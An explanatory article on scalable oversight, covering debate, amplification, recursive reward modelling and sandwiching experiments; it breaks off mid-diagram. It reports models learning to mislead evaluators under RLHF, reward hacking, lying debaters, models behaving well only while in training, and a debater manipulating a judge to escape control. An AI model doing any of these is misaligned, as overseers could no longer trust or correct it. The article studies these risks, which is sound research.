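# How a weaker human judge can check a stronger AI through debate and recursive oversight

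## Why a weaker judge needs help from the system it judges

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot assess unaided. The term also refers to the methods proposed for solving it. In one such method, debate, two AIs argue before a judge, and each earns reward (a score that the AI is trained to increase) for winning. Recursive oversight covers any method that repeatedly breaks a hard task, or the checking of it, into easier tasks. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model, and decides which answer or argument to accept. That decision sets the reward. Papers use many names for the stronger AIs. The plainest are "proposer" for the one that gives and defends an answer, and "critic" for the one that examines the answer and reports its flaws.

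### Training on ratings

The worry behind this work is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which only continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. Contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which response a contractor would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model until its responses scored higher with the reward model. Raters preferred the responses of a small InstructGPT to those of an original GPT-3 more than a hundred times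 its size.

The last step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The reward model stood in for the contractors, so it could learn any mistake they made consistently.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model rates the responses. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), people still compared responses for helpfulness, but a language model compared them for harmlessness, and the rest of the training was exactly the same as in RLHF. AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) cites early studies in which it matched or beat human feedback on benchmarks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) expect that developers could naturally come to use each generation of model to rate the next, so the rater would by design be weaker than the model it rates.

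Both methods are open to reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting errors in how work is scored instead of doing the work well. A rater who cannot tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct rewards both equally.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on people using two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators marked outputs from before and after RLHF as right or wrong, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. Their approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, while correctness barely changed. When the reward model imitated human ratings of the story questions, the evaluators' error rate on those questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing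 between the two possible answers.

In a pilot for the programming half, evaluators tested each program with two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. After training, the model wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests even though they were partly wrong.

These models are small by present standards, and the evaluators were weak because they had limited time. Most of them could have answered the story questions in half an hour. So the failure can happen without a superhuman AI if the rater runs out of time. It can also happen without a human rater. Kenton and colleagues saw reward rise while accuracy fell when a far more capable model was trained against an AI judge.

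### Doing, checking, and neither

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a person can contribute to training. People can do some tasks themselves, such as labelling a photograph, and an AI can learn these by imitation. RLHF suits tasks that people cannot do but can check. In the paper's example, no human could steer a robot's body through a backflip, but anyone can see whether the robot landed it. These two kinds of task resemble two classes of problem in computer science: P, problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, problems whose solutions it can check quickly.

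Some tasks are ones a person can neither do nor check, because the answer is too hard to follow or its flaw is too subtle to notice. An AI that points out flaws would help, since judging whether a specific flaw is real is usually easier than finding one. But the criticism may also be wrong in a way that is just as hard to spot, and then it needs its own critic. Debate and recursive oversight are attempts to end this chain of criticism at something the person can check.

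How hard a task is to check depends on the judge as much as on the task. The story questions in the experiment by Wen and colleagues were easy for a patient reader to check, but often not for a reader with three minutes.

### Slow justification, fast thinking

The proposals for tasks a person cannot check directly all let the AI compute as fast and as long as its hardware allows, but reward it only for what it can justify in statements a person has time to read. They also reward a rival for exposing errors in those statements.

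Debate slows down how an AI justifies its answer, not how it reaches it. Irving and colleagues stressed that debate puts no restriction on the internal structure of the AIs, because they wanted a safe method that could compete with unsafe ones. After training, the system can answer without holding the debate, so the finished product need not be slower. Judging debates during training would still take a lot of human time, so they suggested having a model that predicts the human verdict judge most of them.

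The judge may never see how the AI reached its answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the models wrote private reasoning and then an argument, and the judge saw only the argument. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the rival could not see the private reasoning either. Any protection the judge gets comes from the incentives. A proposer that makes a false statement should lose reward, provided the critic can find the error and the judge can recognise it once the critic points it out.

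Both conditions can fail. In the 2023 slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman asked what happens if the simplest argument for an answer is too complex for any judge. A very long argument may still be checkable, as long as each piece makes sense alone and the critic can direct the judge to the bad piece. But if the argument depends on a step that no person can follow, changing how the AIs are rewarded won't make that step easier to follow.

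### One question, four arrangements

Irving and colleagues used a holiday question as an example, and with a few added details it can illustrate all the arrangements that researchers compare. An American traveller who has no valid passport and leaves in three weeks asks whether to go to Alaska or Bali. Suppose Bali is the better choice overall.

Under direct judging, the AI names a destination and the traveller approves or disapproves using only what she already knows. She approves of Bali if she thinks of beaches, but not if she thinks of her passport. Ordinary RLHF works in much the same way. In experiments, "direct judging" usually means that the judge answers the question alone, with no AI involved, and her score is the baseline that any form of assistance has to beat.

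Consultancy adds an AI that argues for one answer while nobody opposes it. A consultant arguing for Alaska tells the judge, truthfully, that an ordinary passport application will take too long. She can ask it questions, but she has never heard of expedited service, so she doesn't ask about it and books Alaska. Experimenters commonly assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Kenton and colleagues say this simulates the worst case of RLHF, in which the feedback cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, and concede it is probably an easy baseline to beat. They also tested "open" consultancy, where the AI chooses its own side, which seems closer to practice because nobody assigns a deployed chatbot the wrong answer.

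In a debate, a second AI earns reward if the case for Alaska fails. It replies that expedited passport service takes two weeks, which gives the traveller one fact to look up. She has now favoured Bali for the weather, Alaska because of the passport, and Bali again, and at each stage she could not tell from her own knowledge that a consideration was missing. A weaker judge is in the same position, so the help has to come from a system that knows more than the judge does.

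Decomposition, which needs no opponent, splits the question into smaller ones: the weather in each place that month, the cost, and whether the traveller can get there at all. The last splits again, into how soon a passport can arrive and when the flight leaves. The traveller answers each small question herself or gives it to an AI whose work on questions of that size she can check, and the answers are combined into a recommendation. The danger is that a question is split badly. If the sub-question is "how long does a passport take?" and the answer covers only the ordinary service, the recommendation can be wrong even when every later step is correct.

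*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of mixed methods in which people supervise a model with the help of an AI that raises criticisms, and supervise that AI in the same way.

### Stand-ins for a stronger AI

Scalable oversight is meant for questions whose right answers researchers don't know, but they need to know the answers to score a judge. Every experiment therefore has to simulate the gap between the judge and the AI, and there are three common ways to do this.

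The oldest approach is the hidden-information test, in which the debaters see material that the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues described it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In the most common version, the debaters have read a story of several thousand words, while the judge sees only the short passages they quote. The design is clean because anyone who reads the story can settle the question, but for the same reason it leaves out the hardest part of the problem. The judge could understand everything in the story, whereas a superhuman AI would probably exceed its judge in mathematics and logic too, as Kenton and colleagues object. Their debaters and judges also had a tool that confirmed whether a quotation occurred in the text, which is not available in most real disputes. To create a gap in skill instead, Bowman turned to graduate-level science questions that people from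 other sciences find hard even with tens of minutes and a search engine.

A weaker model can also act as the judge, which allows experiments on a scale no panel of people could match. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues covered nine tasks and took about five million model calls. A model judge does have a real deficit in skill, but its blind spots may differ from a person's. The researchers also suspected that their judges' training had prepared them better for answering questions directly than for weighing debates, which would make debate look worse than it is. The gap in skill can also be much smaller than the one people worry about. In the 2026 experiments, the judge model solved about 67% of the held-out mathematics problems on its own, while the model it supervised peaked at about 75% under debate.

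The third design keeps people in the experiment. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed choosing a task at which an existing model is better than one group of people and worse than another. She called this "sandwiching". The non-experts try to get expert-quality work out of the model any way they can. The experts take no part until the end, when they score the result. In one of her examples, people who cannot program supervise a model that writes code.

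Bowman and colleagues ran a first, simplified version. Participants could chat with a model of 52 billion parameters but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The other concerned stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question. These were the percentages of correct answers:

| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
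|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, votes pooled | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People who chatted with an unreliable assistant did better than the assistant and better than they had done alone. That was encouraging in 2022, with a model far weaker than today's, but the participants were overconfident. When their pooled vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, the answer was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories. Participants had sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible and were hard to check.

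The sample was also small, with 100 questions per condition and four people per task. The researchers had dropped a fifth person from each group for doing too well without help, which preserved the gap but made it harder to see cases where the model's help was useless. Participants learned the correct answer after each question, which nobody supervising a stronger system would be able to do. The assistant made mistakes but had no incentive to mislead. Bowman and colleagues thought debate would be a harder and more realistic test because a debater on the wrong side does have that incentive.

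Some readers doubted that anyone could solve the full version of sandwiching. One commenter on Cotra's post gave an 80% chance that no solution would carry over from one field to another without major conceptual progress. The commenter argued that the problem is centuries old. In the commenter's example, a business owner who knows what she wants and a lawyer who knows the law usually draft a worse contract together than an owner who is also a lawyer would. Someone replied that hardly anyone had worked on the AI version yet, so it might be anywhere from fairly easy to very hard.

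Sandwiching also needs experts who are better at the task than the model, because they score the result. Once a model is better than every human, no such experts remain. Cotra hoped that a technique that had worked in several fields, for people at several levels of ability, would keep working as models surpassed the best humans, but the experiment cannot test that extrapolation. She was less hopeful about a model that behaves well during training because it has recognised that it is in training, and she acknowledged that her proposed projects were not designed to catch one.

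## The 2018 debate proposal and its test on images of digits

Sandwiching needs experts to score the result. Debate gets its score from a contest between two AIs, and Irving and colleagues gave the contest simple rules:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater wins.
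5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The debate is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both behaved honestly, but thought this would make things worse. Because nobody has a definition of honesty to score them by, the debaters could agree on compatible lies and both collect the reward. The judge follows a simple instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Unlike in a school debate, the debaters choose what to argue for, and refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win.

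The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater that lies will usually lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, so training that rewards winning should teach both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters would do this at every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. They wanted to get close to an equilibrium through self-play, in which copies of a model train by competing against each other. Self-play had already produced superhuman Go programs. They wrote that whether the claim holds is an empirical question, and that it could hold in some settings and fail in others.

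During training, the debate determines the reward for the answer in step 2. A model that keeps losing debates because it can't defend its answers should learn to start with answers it can defend. After training, users need only step 2, although the model could still simulate a debate to improve its answer.

### One line through a tree of arguments

In the holiday example, the dispute between Alaska and Bali depended on a passport. The debaters could have argued about beaches, jet lag or the price of the flight instead, and each of those points has its own possible replies. The full case for Bali is a tree of arguments far too large to show anyone, and a debate follows only one path through it.

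That path is still evidence about the rest of the tree, because a capable debater picks the line of argument it expects to win. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) sketches another path, in which the debater for Alaska says Bali is too hot and its opponent replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. The first debater then says Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but the opponent points out that it is January, so Alaska loses here too. If a strong debater passed over this line to argue about the passport and lost, the judge can infer that arguing about the heat would also have lost.

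How reliable the inference is depends on the debaters' skill. If a debater loses because it overlooked its best argument, the path the debate took reveals little about the other paths. "Optimal play" assumes that each debater always makes the best available statement, taking into account every reply that could follow.

Debaters may not change their answers. If the debater for Alaska responds to Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", it loses even if Hawaii is the best choice, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska. This gives the debater a reason to open with Hawaii next time. If the judge could reliably compare any two destinations, the debate could end after the two opening answers, because the best destination would beat any other. She usually can't, so the debate continues until one side sees no way to change her mind and resigns. Her own confidence is a poor guide to when to stop, as the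 passport example showed.

Irving and colleagues compared debate to Go. A novice cannot tell which opening move is best, but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

### From quick checks to PSPACE

To work out how much a debate could add to a limited judge, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a fast computer program. "Fast" here means polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power. The problems that this judge can settle depend on how many statements it hears:

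| What the judge hears | What has to be true for a "yes" | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | The judge's program accepts it | P |
| One statement | Some statement makes the judge accept | NP |
| A statement and a reply | Some statement makes the judge accept whatever the reply | Σ₂P |
| A number of statements that grows polynomially with the question | Some statement, whatever the reply, has a further statement, and so on, that makes the judge accept | PSPACE |

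The third row corresponds to a two-round game. Alice, the proposer, needs a statement that holds up against any objection from Bob, the critic. The question "Is there a destination that no other destination beats?" has this form.

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include playing Go perfectly with a turn limit and running a simulation for an exponential number of steps. Debate can settle any yes-or-no question in PSPACE because, by a standard theorem, every such question can be written in the form in the last row, ending in a check that a fast program can do. That form sets the rules of a debate, in which Alice chooses wherever "some" appears and Bob chooses wherever "whatever" appears. If the true answer is yes, Alice has a winning statement at every turn, and if it is no, Bob always has a winning reply.

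Computer scientists widely believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. PSPACE also corresponds to recursion of polynomial depth, so Irving and colleagues saw debate as a close relative of amplification, a method that splits questions into smaller ones.

They called the result an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem assumes a judge that never errs and debaters that can compute anything. Later proofs relax or sharpen parts of the theorem. For example, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

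### Counting primes by argument

Irving and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a debate about how many prime numbers lie below some limit. If the limit is 32, the correct count is 11, but Alice might say 12. She must then say how many fall in each half of the range, and the judge checks that her two numbers add up to her total. Bob points to a half where her count is wrong, and she has to split that half in the same way.

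| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Her counts for the two halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | 12 | 11 | 6 and 6 | 17–32 |
| 17–32 | 6 | 5 | 3 and 3 | 25–32 |
| 25–32 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 25–28 |
| 25–28 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 27–28 |
| 27–28 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 27 |

After five halvings, Alice is claiming that 27 is prime. The judge finds that 27 is 3 times 9, and Alice loses.

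She could have hidden the extra prime somewhere else, but she could not have kept it out of both halves, because when two halves add up to a total that is too high, at least one of them is too high as well. If she had said 11 at the start, she could have given the true count at every stage, and Bob would have had no winning move.

The judge's work grows very slowly with the range. For the primes up to about a trillion, forty halvings are enough, so the judge does forty additions and tests one number. Bob's work grows much faster, because he has to know which half contains the error. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes a number of steps close to the square root of the range, so counting soon becomes infeasible for any real computer as the range grows. The theorem assumes that Bob can always identify the wrong half, but a real critic might suspect that the total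 is wrong without knowing which half to dispute.

The same halving works for a long simulation. Alice gives its final state and its state at the halfway point, Bob disputes one half, and they keep halving until they disagree about a single step. But the simulation has to be deterministic. If each step includes random noise, Alice can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible while the final result is very improbable, and Bob has no single false step to point to. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes the theorem hold again, but Irving and colleagues doubted that any real system could learn to play that version, and they left the problem open.

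### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Language models in 2018 could not debate well enough to test the idea, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on images instead. They used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Two debaters saw the whole digit, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed, four or six in total. These pixels took the place of statements in a debate.

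The judge was an image classifier that the researchers had already trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. They left it unchanged during the debates. Training it together with the debaters would have used the correct labels at the stage where debate is supposed to work without them. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) shows another danger of letting a judge adapt to its helper. In an artificial data set, the two can coordinate so that the judge always reaches the right verdict even though the features it receives are uninformative, so its accuracy would not be evidence that anyone had made a good argument.

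One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They named their digits, then took turns revealing one pixel at a time. At the end, the judge compared only its scores for the two named digits.

The debaters chose pixels using Monte Carlo tree search rather than trained models. This technique, used in Go programs, tries out many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. For each move, the search tried 10,000 continuations and scored them by consulting the judge. The liar tried all nine false digits for every image, and the honest debater failed if any of them convinced the judge. Because search is noisy, taking the best of nine attempts would overstate the liar's success, so the researchers averaged three runs for each lie.

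They also ran a harder version in which the liar did not commit to a digit. It won if the judge's top guess among all ten digits was wrong in any way. The table gives the percentage of images on which the true digit won:

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

Much of the improvement in the headline results, shown in the last column, comes from commitment. With four pixels, debate alone added 11.5 percentage points and commitment another 25.5. With six, the two contributions were about equal. Without commitment, the lying debater can wait to see which false digit the revealed pixels fit. Commitment forces it to defend one digit throughout and lets the honest debater know from the start which lie to attack. Irving and colleagues considered the committed version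 closer to the game they intended, since a debater that switches answers is supposed to lose.

When they announced the work, Irving and colleagues suggested that honesty wins here because an image is more likely to contain pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie. In one sample game, the liar claimed that a 5 was a 6 and revealed pixels along the bottom curve, which both digits share. The honest debater answered with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none.

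The liar did best when claiming that a digit was an 8 or a 9, for example by passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The ban on revealing black pixels probably caused this, because the simplest way to prove that a digit is not an 8 is to show an empty, black pixel where an 8 would have ink.

### What true pixels leave out

A revealed pixel is always genuine, so the liar could mislead only through its choice of pixels, whereas a liar arguing in words could also make things up. The experiment is therefore evidence that choosing which facts to reveal helps an honest debater more than a dishonest one, at least with this judge and these images. It provides very little evidence about whether refuting a false statement is easier than making one, the claim the whole proposal depends on.

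Debate may need some information that nobody can fake. As Irving and colleagues point out, two debaters cannot usefully argue about a coin flip if the judge never sees the coin. But many disputes have no evidence as reliable as a pixel to settle the argument.

The experiment also assigned one debater to be honest. If honesty wins under near-perfect search, then a debater trained to optimal play would be honest, but the experiment did not train any debaters. The search could query the judge itself on the test images, so the debaters never had to predict the judge's response.

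Irving and colleagues also built a website for a second game, which was closer to real debate. Two people argue over whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, while a third person, who can't see it, judges. The debaters may say anything, true or false, and draw rectangles to show the judge where to imagine what they describe. Each can reveal one pixel of the picture. If an honest debater describes a cat's green eye, the liar might say it is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would continue above and below the rectangle, and the argument narrows until one pixel can settle it. Often nobody needs to reveal the pixel, because a debater who could refute a claim about a colour by revealing it, but doesn't, has in effect conceded the claim.

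The honest player usually won these informal games, but *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives a reason to discount that result. A judge can ask both players to name as many details of the picture as they can in fifteen seconds. The honest player describes what is there, while the liar has to invent details and keep them consistent, which is hard for a person but might not be for an AI.

The same paper describes an informal debate about theoretical computer science that the liar won. The lay judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert didn't notice. In the next attempt, the organisers let the judge ask questions throughout.

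### Reasons the authors gave for doubt

Irving and colleagues spent much of their paper on how debate might fail, starting with the judge. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and one path through the tree may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate may help judges above some threshold of ability reach better answers than they could alone, but worsen the biases of judges below it. The paper presents this as intuition and leaves open which side of the threshold people fall on.

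The judge may also not understand the material. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is a certain lemma on page 1729. Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they argue until one small inference remains. Suppose the inference is that because the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, there is only one forgetful functor, and left adjoints are unique, there is only one free functor. If Alice accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion, a judge who knows none of the terms can still see that Alice is wrong. Alice can't then point to a different flaw, because she said that this was the first one. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, with good reason, since a judge who treats the terms as meaningless symbols may miss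 one that changes its meaning between two lines.

Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence rather than a single decisive step. A debater could summarise the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. That works when the pieces combine in a way as simple as addition, as the primes did, but Irving and colleagues were unsure whether it works in other cases.

"AI safety via debate" also raised concerns about training. Two debaters might learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. If one started lying again, it could beat the other. A debater that expects to lose might also gamble on a misleading argument, much as a Go player who is behind starts a large fight. Giving graded scores instead of a simple win or loss might discourage this. Even if perfect play is honest, real systems play imperfectly, and nobody had shown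 that nearly perfect play is nearly honest.

"AI Safety via Debate" acknowledges that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. Its main protections are to keep statements short and to let the opponent win by exposing an attempt at manipulation. These protections could fail if an AI that had behaved well throughout training suddenly managed to manipulate a judge, because that first success might be enough to free it from control.

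*Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* raises a problem that would remain even with an intelligent and well-meaning judge. Such a judge wants many things besides an answer to the question, so if a debater can offer something she values more, offering it instead of an answer may win the debate. Its author was over 99% confident that the problem arises under optimal play, but much less sure that nobody would find a trivial fix.

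Most of these worries remain. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* still listed good enough human input and guarantees that training explores enough strategies among the things debate needs.

### When the winning answer is the true one

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) turned the pixel game into a mathematical model. A world in the model is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The answer to a question is a quantity that depends on those features and also lies between 0 and 1. The debaters know every feature. Each debater reveals one feature per round, so after *N* rounds the judge has learned 2*N* of them. She starts with correct beliefs about how likely each possible world is and updates them by the rules of probability. The debater whose answer is closer to her final estimate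 wins, and the margin is the difference between the two answers' distances from that estimate.

They call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always leads to an answer with no error. A debate long enough for each debater to reveal *N* features is truth-promoting if the answer depends on at most *N* features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If the answer depends on *N* + 1 features, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

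The counterexamples match familiar kinds of bad argument. Suppose the question is whether a long list of conditions all hold, and they do. The honest debater has to show that every one holds, while the liar only has to talk about something else. If the judge thought each condition very unlikely beforehand, her estimate that they all hold stays near zero if even one hasn't been shown.

Other questions stay unsettled until every feature is revealed. If the question is whether an odd number of features have the value 1, any feature still hidden can reverse the answer. A judge who considers both values equally likely gives each answer a probability of one half until she has seen every feature. If she thinks 1s are rare, she becomes confident after each revelation that no more are coming, so each new 1 flips her from one confident answer to the other.

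A liar can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, as with the passport and the expedited service. The judge's estimate drops sharply, and the honest debater must spend a turn revealing the solution. With enough such problems, the debate ends before the honest debater can answer them all, and the problems can be designed so that each takes several turns to answer.

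Kovařík and Carey suggest a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer, which is to swap the order in which the debaters speak. If the result changes much, the debate is probably not tracking the truth, because some optimal answer must be wrong by at least half the gap between the judge's two possible final estimates. The digit experiment fits this, since speaking order mattered more where the honest debater won less often. With four pixels and an uncommitted liar, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time going first and 68.4% going second. With a committed liar, the figures were 83.8% and 86.7%. But a small gap is only weak evidence that the debate is tracking the truth. In the example of the long list of conditions, the judge can wrongly end with an estimate near zero whoever speaks first.

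Debate works better when each argument is an independent piece of evidence. Each argument then shifts the judge's log odds by a fixed amount, and the shifts add up. The order of speaking doesn't matter, there is a single best answer for both debaters, and the judge can end the debate early once the side that is behind has no arguments strong enough to catch up.

Even then, a short debate can mislead. Suppose there are a hundred arguments of strength 0.1 for the truth and three of strength 1 for the lie. The full evidence favours the truth by 10 to 3, but after three rounds the judge has heard 0.3 for the truth and 3 for the lie. In general, her remaining error is the difference between the amounts of evidence that each side has not yet presented.

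Kovařík and Carey also give a bound for questions in which each feature matters at most half as much as the one before. In this version, each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. If *L* measures how strongly the answer can vary with the features, the error after *N* rounds is at most *L* divided by 2 to the power of √*N*, with the root rounded down. After sixteen rounds, the error is at most *L*/16. A debate can therefore come close to the truth long before the judge has seen everything, provided that whatever remains unrevealed is known to matter little.

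The judge in the model calculates perfectly, but treats the features she sees as if nobody had selected them to persuade her. The digit classifier had the same weakness, because it was trained on randomly selected pixels and then had to judge pixels that the debaters had carefully chosen.

The debaters in the model never lie about a feature. Kovařík and Carey justify this by assuming that the opponent would point out a lie and the judge could test it. The debaters also cannot make broad claims such as "this brown patch is the dog's ear", which commit a debater to many smaller facts that the opponent can attack. Kovařík and Carey thought such commitments were critical to whether debate succeeds in practice.

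## Splitting work into parts a person can check

A debate shows the judge one path through a tree of arguments. A few months after the debate proposal, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described iterated amplification, which has no opponent and covers every branch.

### Iterated amplification

Their example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. A person who picks one on sight may choose badly, and she wouldn't find out for about ten years. With copies of an AI to help, she can ask narrower questions first: how useful is each design, what does it cost, and what could go wrong? The cost question splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and the construction question splits into which past projects are comparable and how this one differs from them. The person then weighs the answers, which includes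 making value judgements, such as how much risk the city should accept. The AI is supposed to learn those from her along with the facts.

Training repeats three steps:

1. The person takes a question, puts a few sub-questions to the current model, and uses the replies to write an answer.
2. The researchers train the model to give that answer directly, without the sub-questions.
3. The person takes new questions, with the improved model as her assistant.

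*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) summarizes the loop as repeatedly training a model to imitate a person who has access to that model.

At the start, the model's replies are useless, so the person can answer only the questions she could answer alone, and the model learns to copy those answers. She can then use the model's answers to help with slightly harder questions, and the model learns those answers in turn. The copies don't have to work together efficiently. If ten of them do 10% better than one, the model still has something better to imitate in the next round.

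If training works, the final model gives roughly the answers that a very large team of copies of the person would reach, though it may reach them differently. Each round of training uses only one level of splitting, and the model can learn to answer a question as a whole, so amplification, like debate, does not restrict how the AI reasons. To save the person's time, a second model learns to split questions and combine answers as she does, and then does most of that work for her.

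Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five puzzles. In one, each of 64 items on a list points to some item on the same list, and the question is where you end up if you start at one item and make, for example, 40 hops. This can be split into asking where the first 20 hops lead and where another 20 hops lead from there. Repeated splitting ends at single hops, which anyone can look up. The model learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that splits questions, depending on the puzzle, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

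A hand-written program split up the questions in these experiments. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results therefore don't show whether people can split up real tasks. The puzzles did give an early sign that errors on easier questions carry over to harder ones. Accuracy was slightly lower at each extra level of splitting, because the model had to answer several easier questions correctly to get one harder question right.

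### Recursive reward modelling

In the version of amplification that Christiano and colleagues tested, the model copies an answer that the person has put together with help. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a version in which the person only has to judge. The method, recursive reward modelling, starts with ordinary RLHF, in which a user rates a model's work. When the work becomes too hard for the user to rate alone, AIs that she has already trained on easier tasks help her rate it. Those ratings train a more capable AI, which can help with the next task.

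Suppose a user wants to train an AI to write fantasy novels. Rating one draft means reading the whole book, and training needs many ratings. So the user first trains assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do each of these jobs, so the user can rate the assistants herself. She then uses their reports to rate the novels.

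Leike and colleagues describe this as a form of iterated amplification that uses learned rewards instead of imitation. It assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. They concede that this assumption fails for a bare yes-or-no answer, which takes as much work to judge as to find, but they expect it to hold if the AI also has to explain its answer.

The list of things to check also has to be complete. If no assistant checks whether the plot is original, training neither rewards nor penalizes originality, and the novelist AI's plots may become more or less original. The traveller's question about passports in the holiday example went wrong for the same reason. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI propose the list and another point out what it omits, which brings back something like a critic.

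As tasks get harder, the user does a smaller share of the checking and relies more on her assistants. Leike and colleagues left open whether an assistant's small mistakes would cause larger ones in the AI it helps to train. They argued that one could prove by induction that the whole series is aligned, but only if the mistakes stay bounded. The proof would show that the first AI is aligned, and then that if any AI in the series is aligned, the next one is too.

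### One branch or all of them

If every question splits into four and the splitting goes five levels deep, there are 1,024 small questions at the bottom. An amplified answer depends on all of them, while a debate reaches only the one at the end of the branch that the debaters chose to dispute.

A debater answers sub-questions while also defending its answer to the main question, so it has a reason to slant its answers to the sub-questions. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each sub-question and gains nothing by favouring one side. Christiano and colleagues considered this the largest conceptual difference between the two methods. However, nobody in amplification is rewarded for finding mistakes, so the person combining the answers has to notice a bad one herself.

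Debate is unreliable when the critic cannot find the faulty branch, and amplification is unreliable when small errors are spread over many branches. If an answer is right only when all 100 of its sub-answers are right, and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the answer has only a 37% chance of being right. A proof has this strict requirement, since one wrong step makes it invalid, but many real questions don't need every sub-answer to be exactly right. For example, a cost estimate can still be useful if a few items are slightly wrong.

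### Summarising a book in 224 steps

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) moved from puzzles to summarising whole books. Their raters took more than twelve hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarise it. Collecting training data that way would have cost more than fifty times as much per example as their method, which combined ideas from amplification and recursive reward modelling.

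A fixed program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), preferring to cut at paragraph or chapter breaks. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage. The program then joined ten to thirteen of these summaries, and the same model summarised the joined text. It repeated this until one summary was left. A typical book had about 200 passages and 20 summaries at the next level, which gives a tree like this:

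```
1 summary of the book (up to 384 tokens)
    made from 3 summaries, up to 1,152 tokens of input
└── 3 summaries of large parts (up to 384 tokens each)
        made from 6 or 7 summaries, up to 1,344 tokens of input
    └── 20 summaries of shorter parts (up to 192 tokens each)
            made from 10 summaries, up to 1,280 tokens of input
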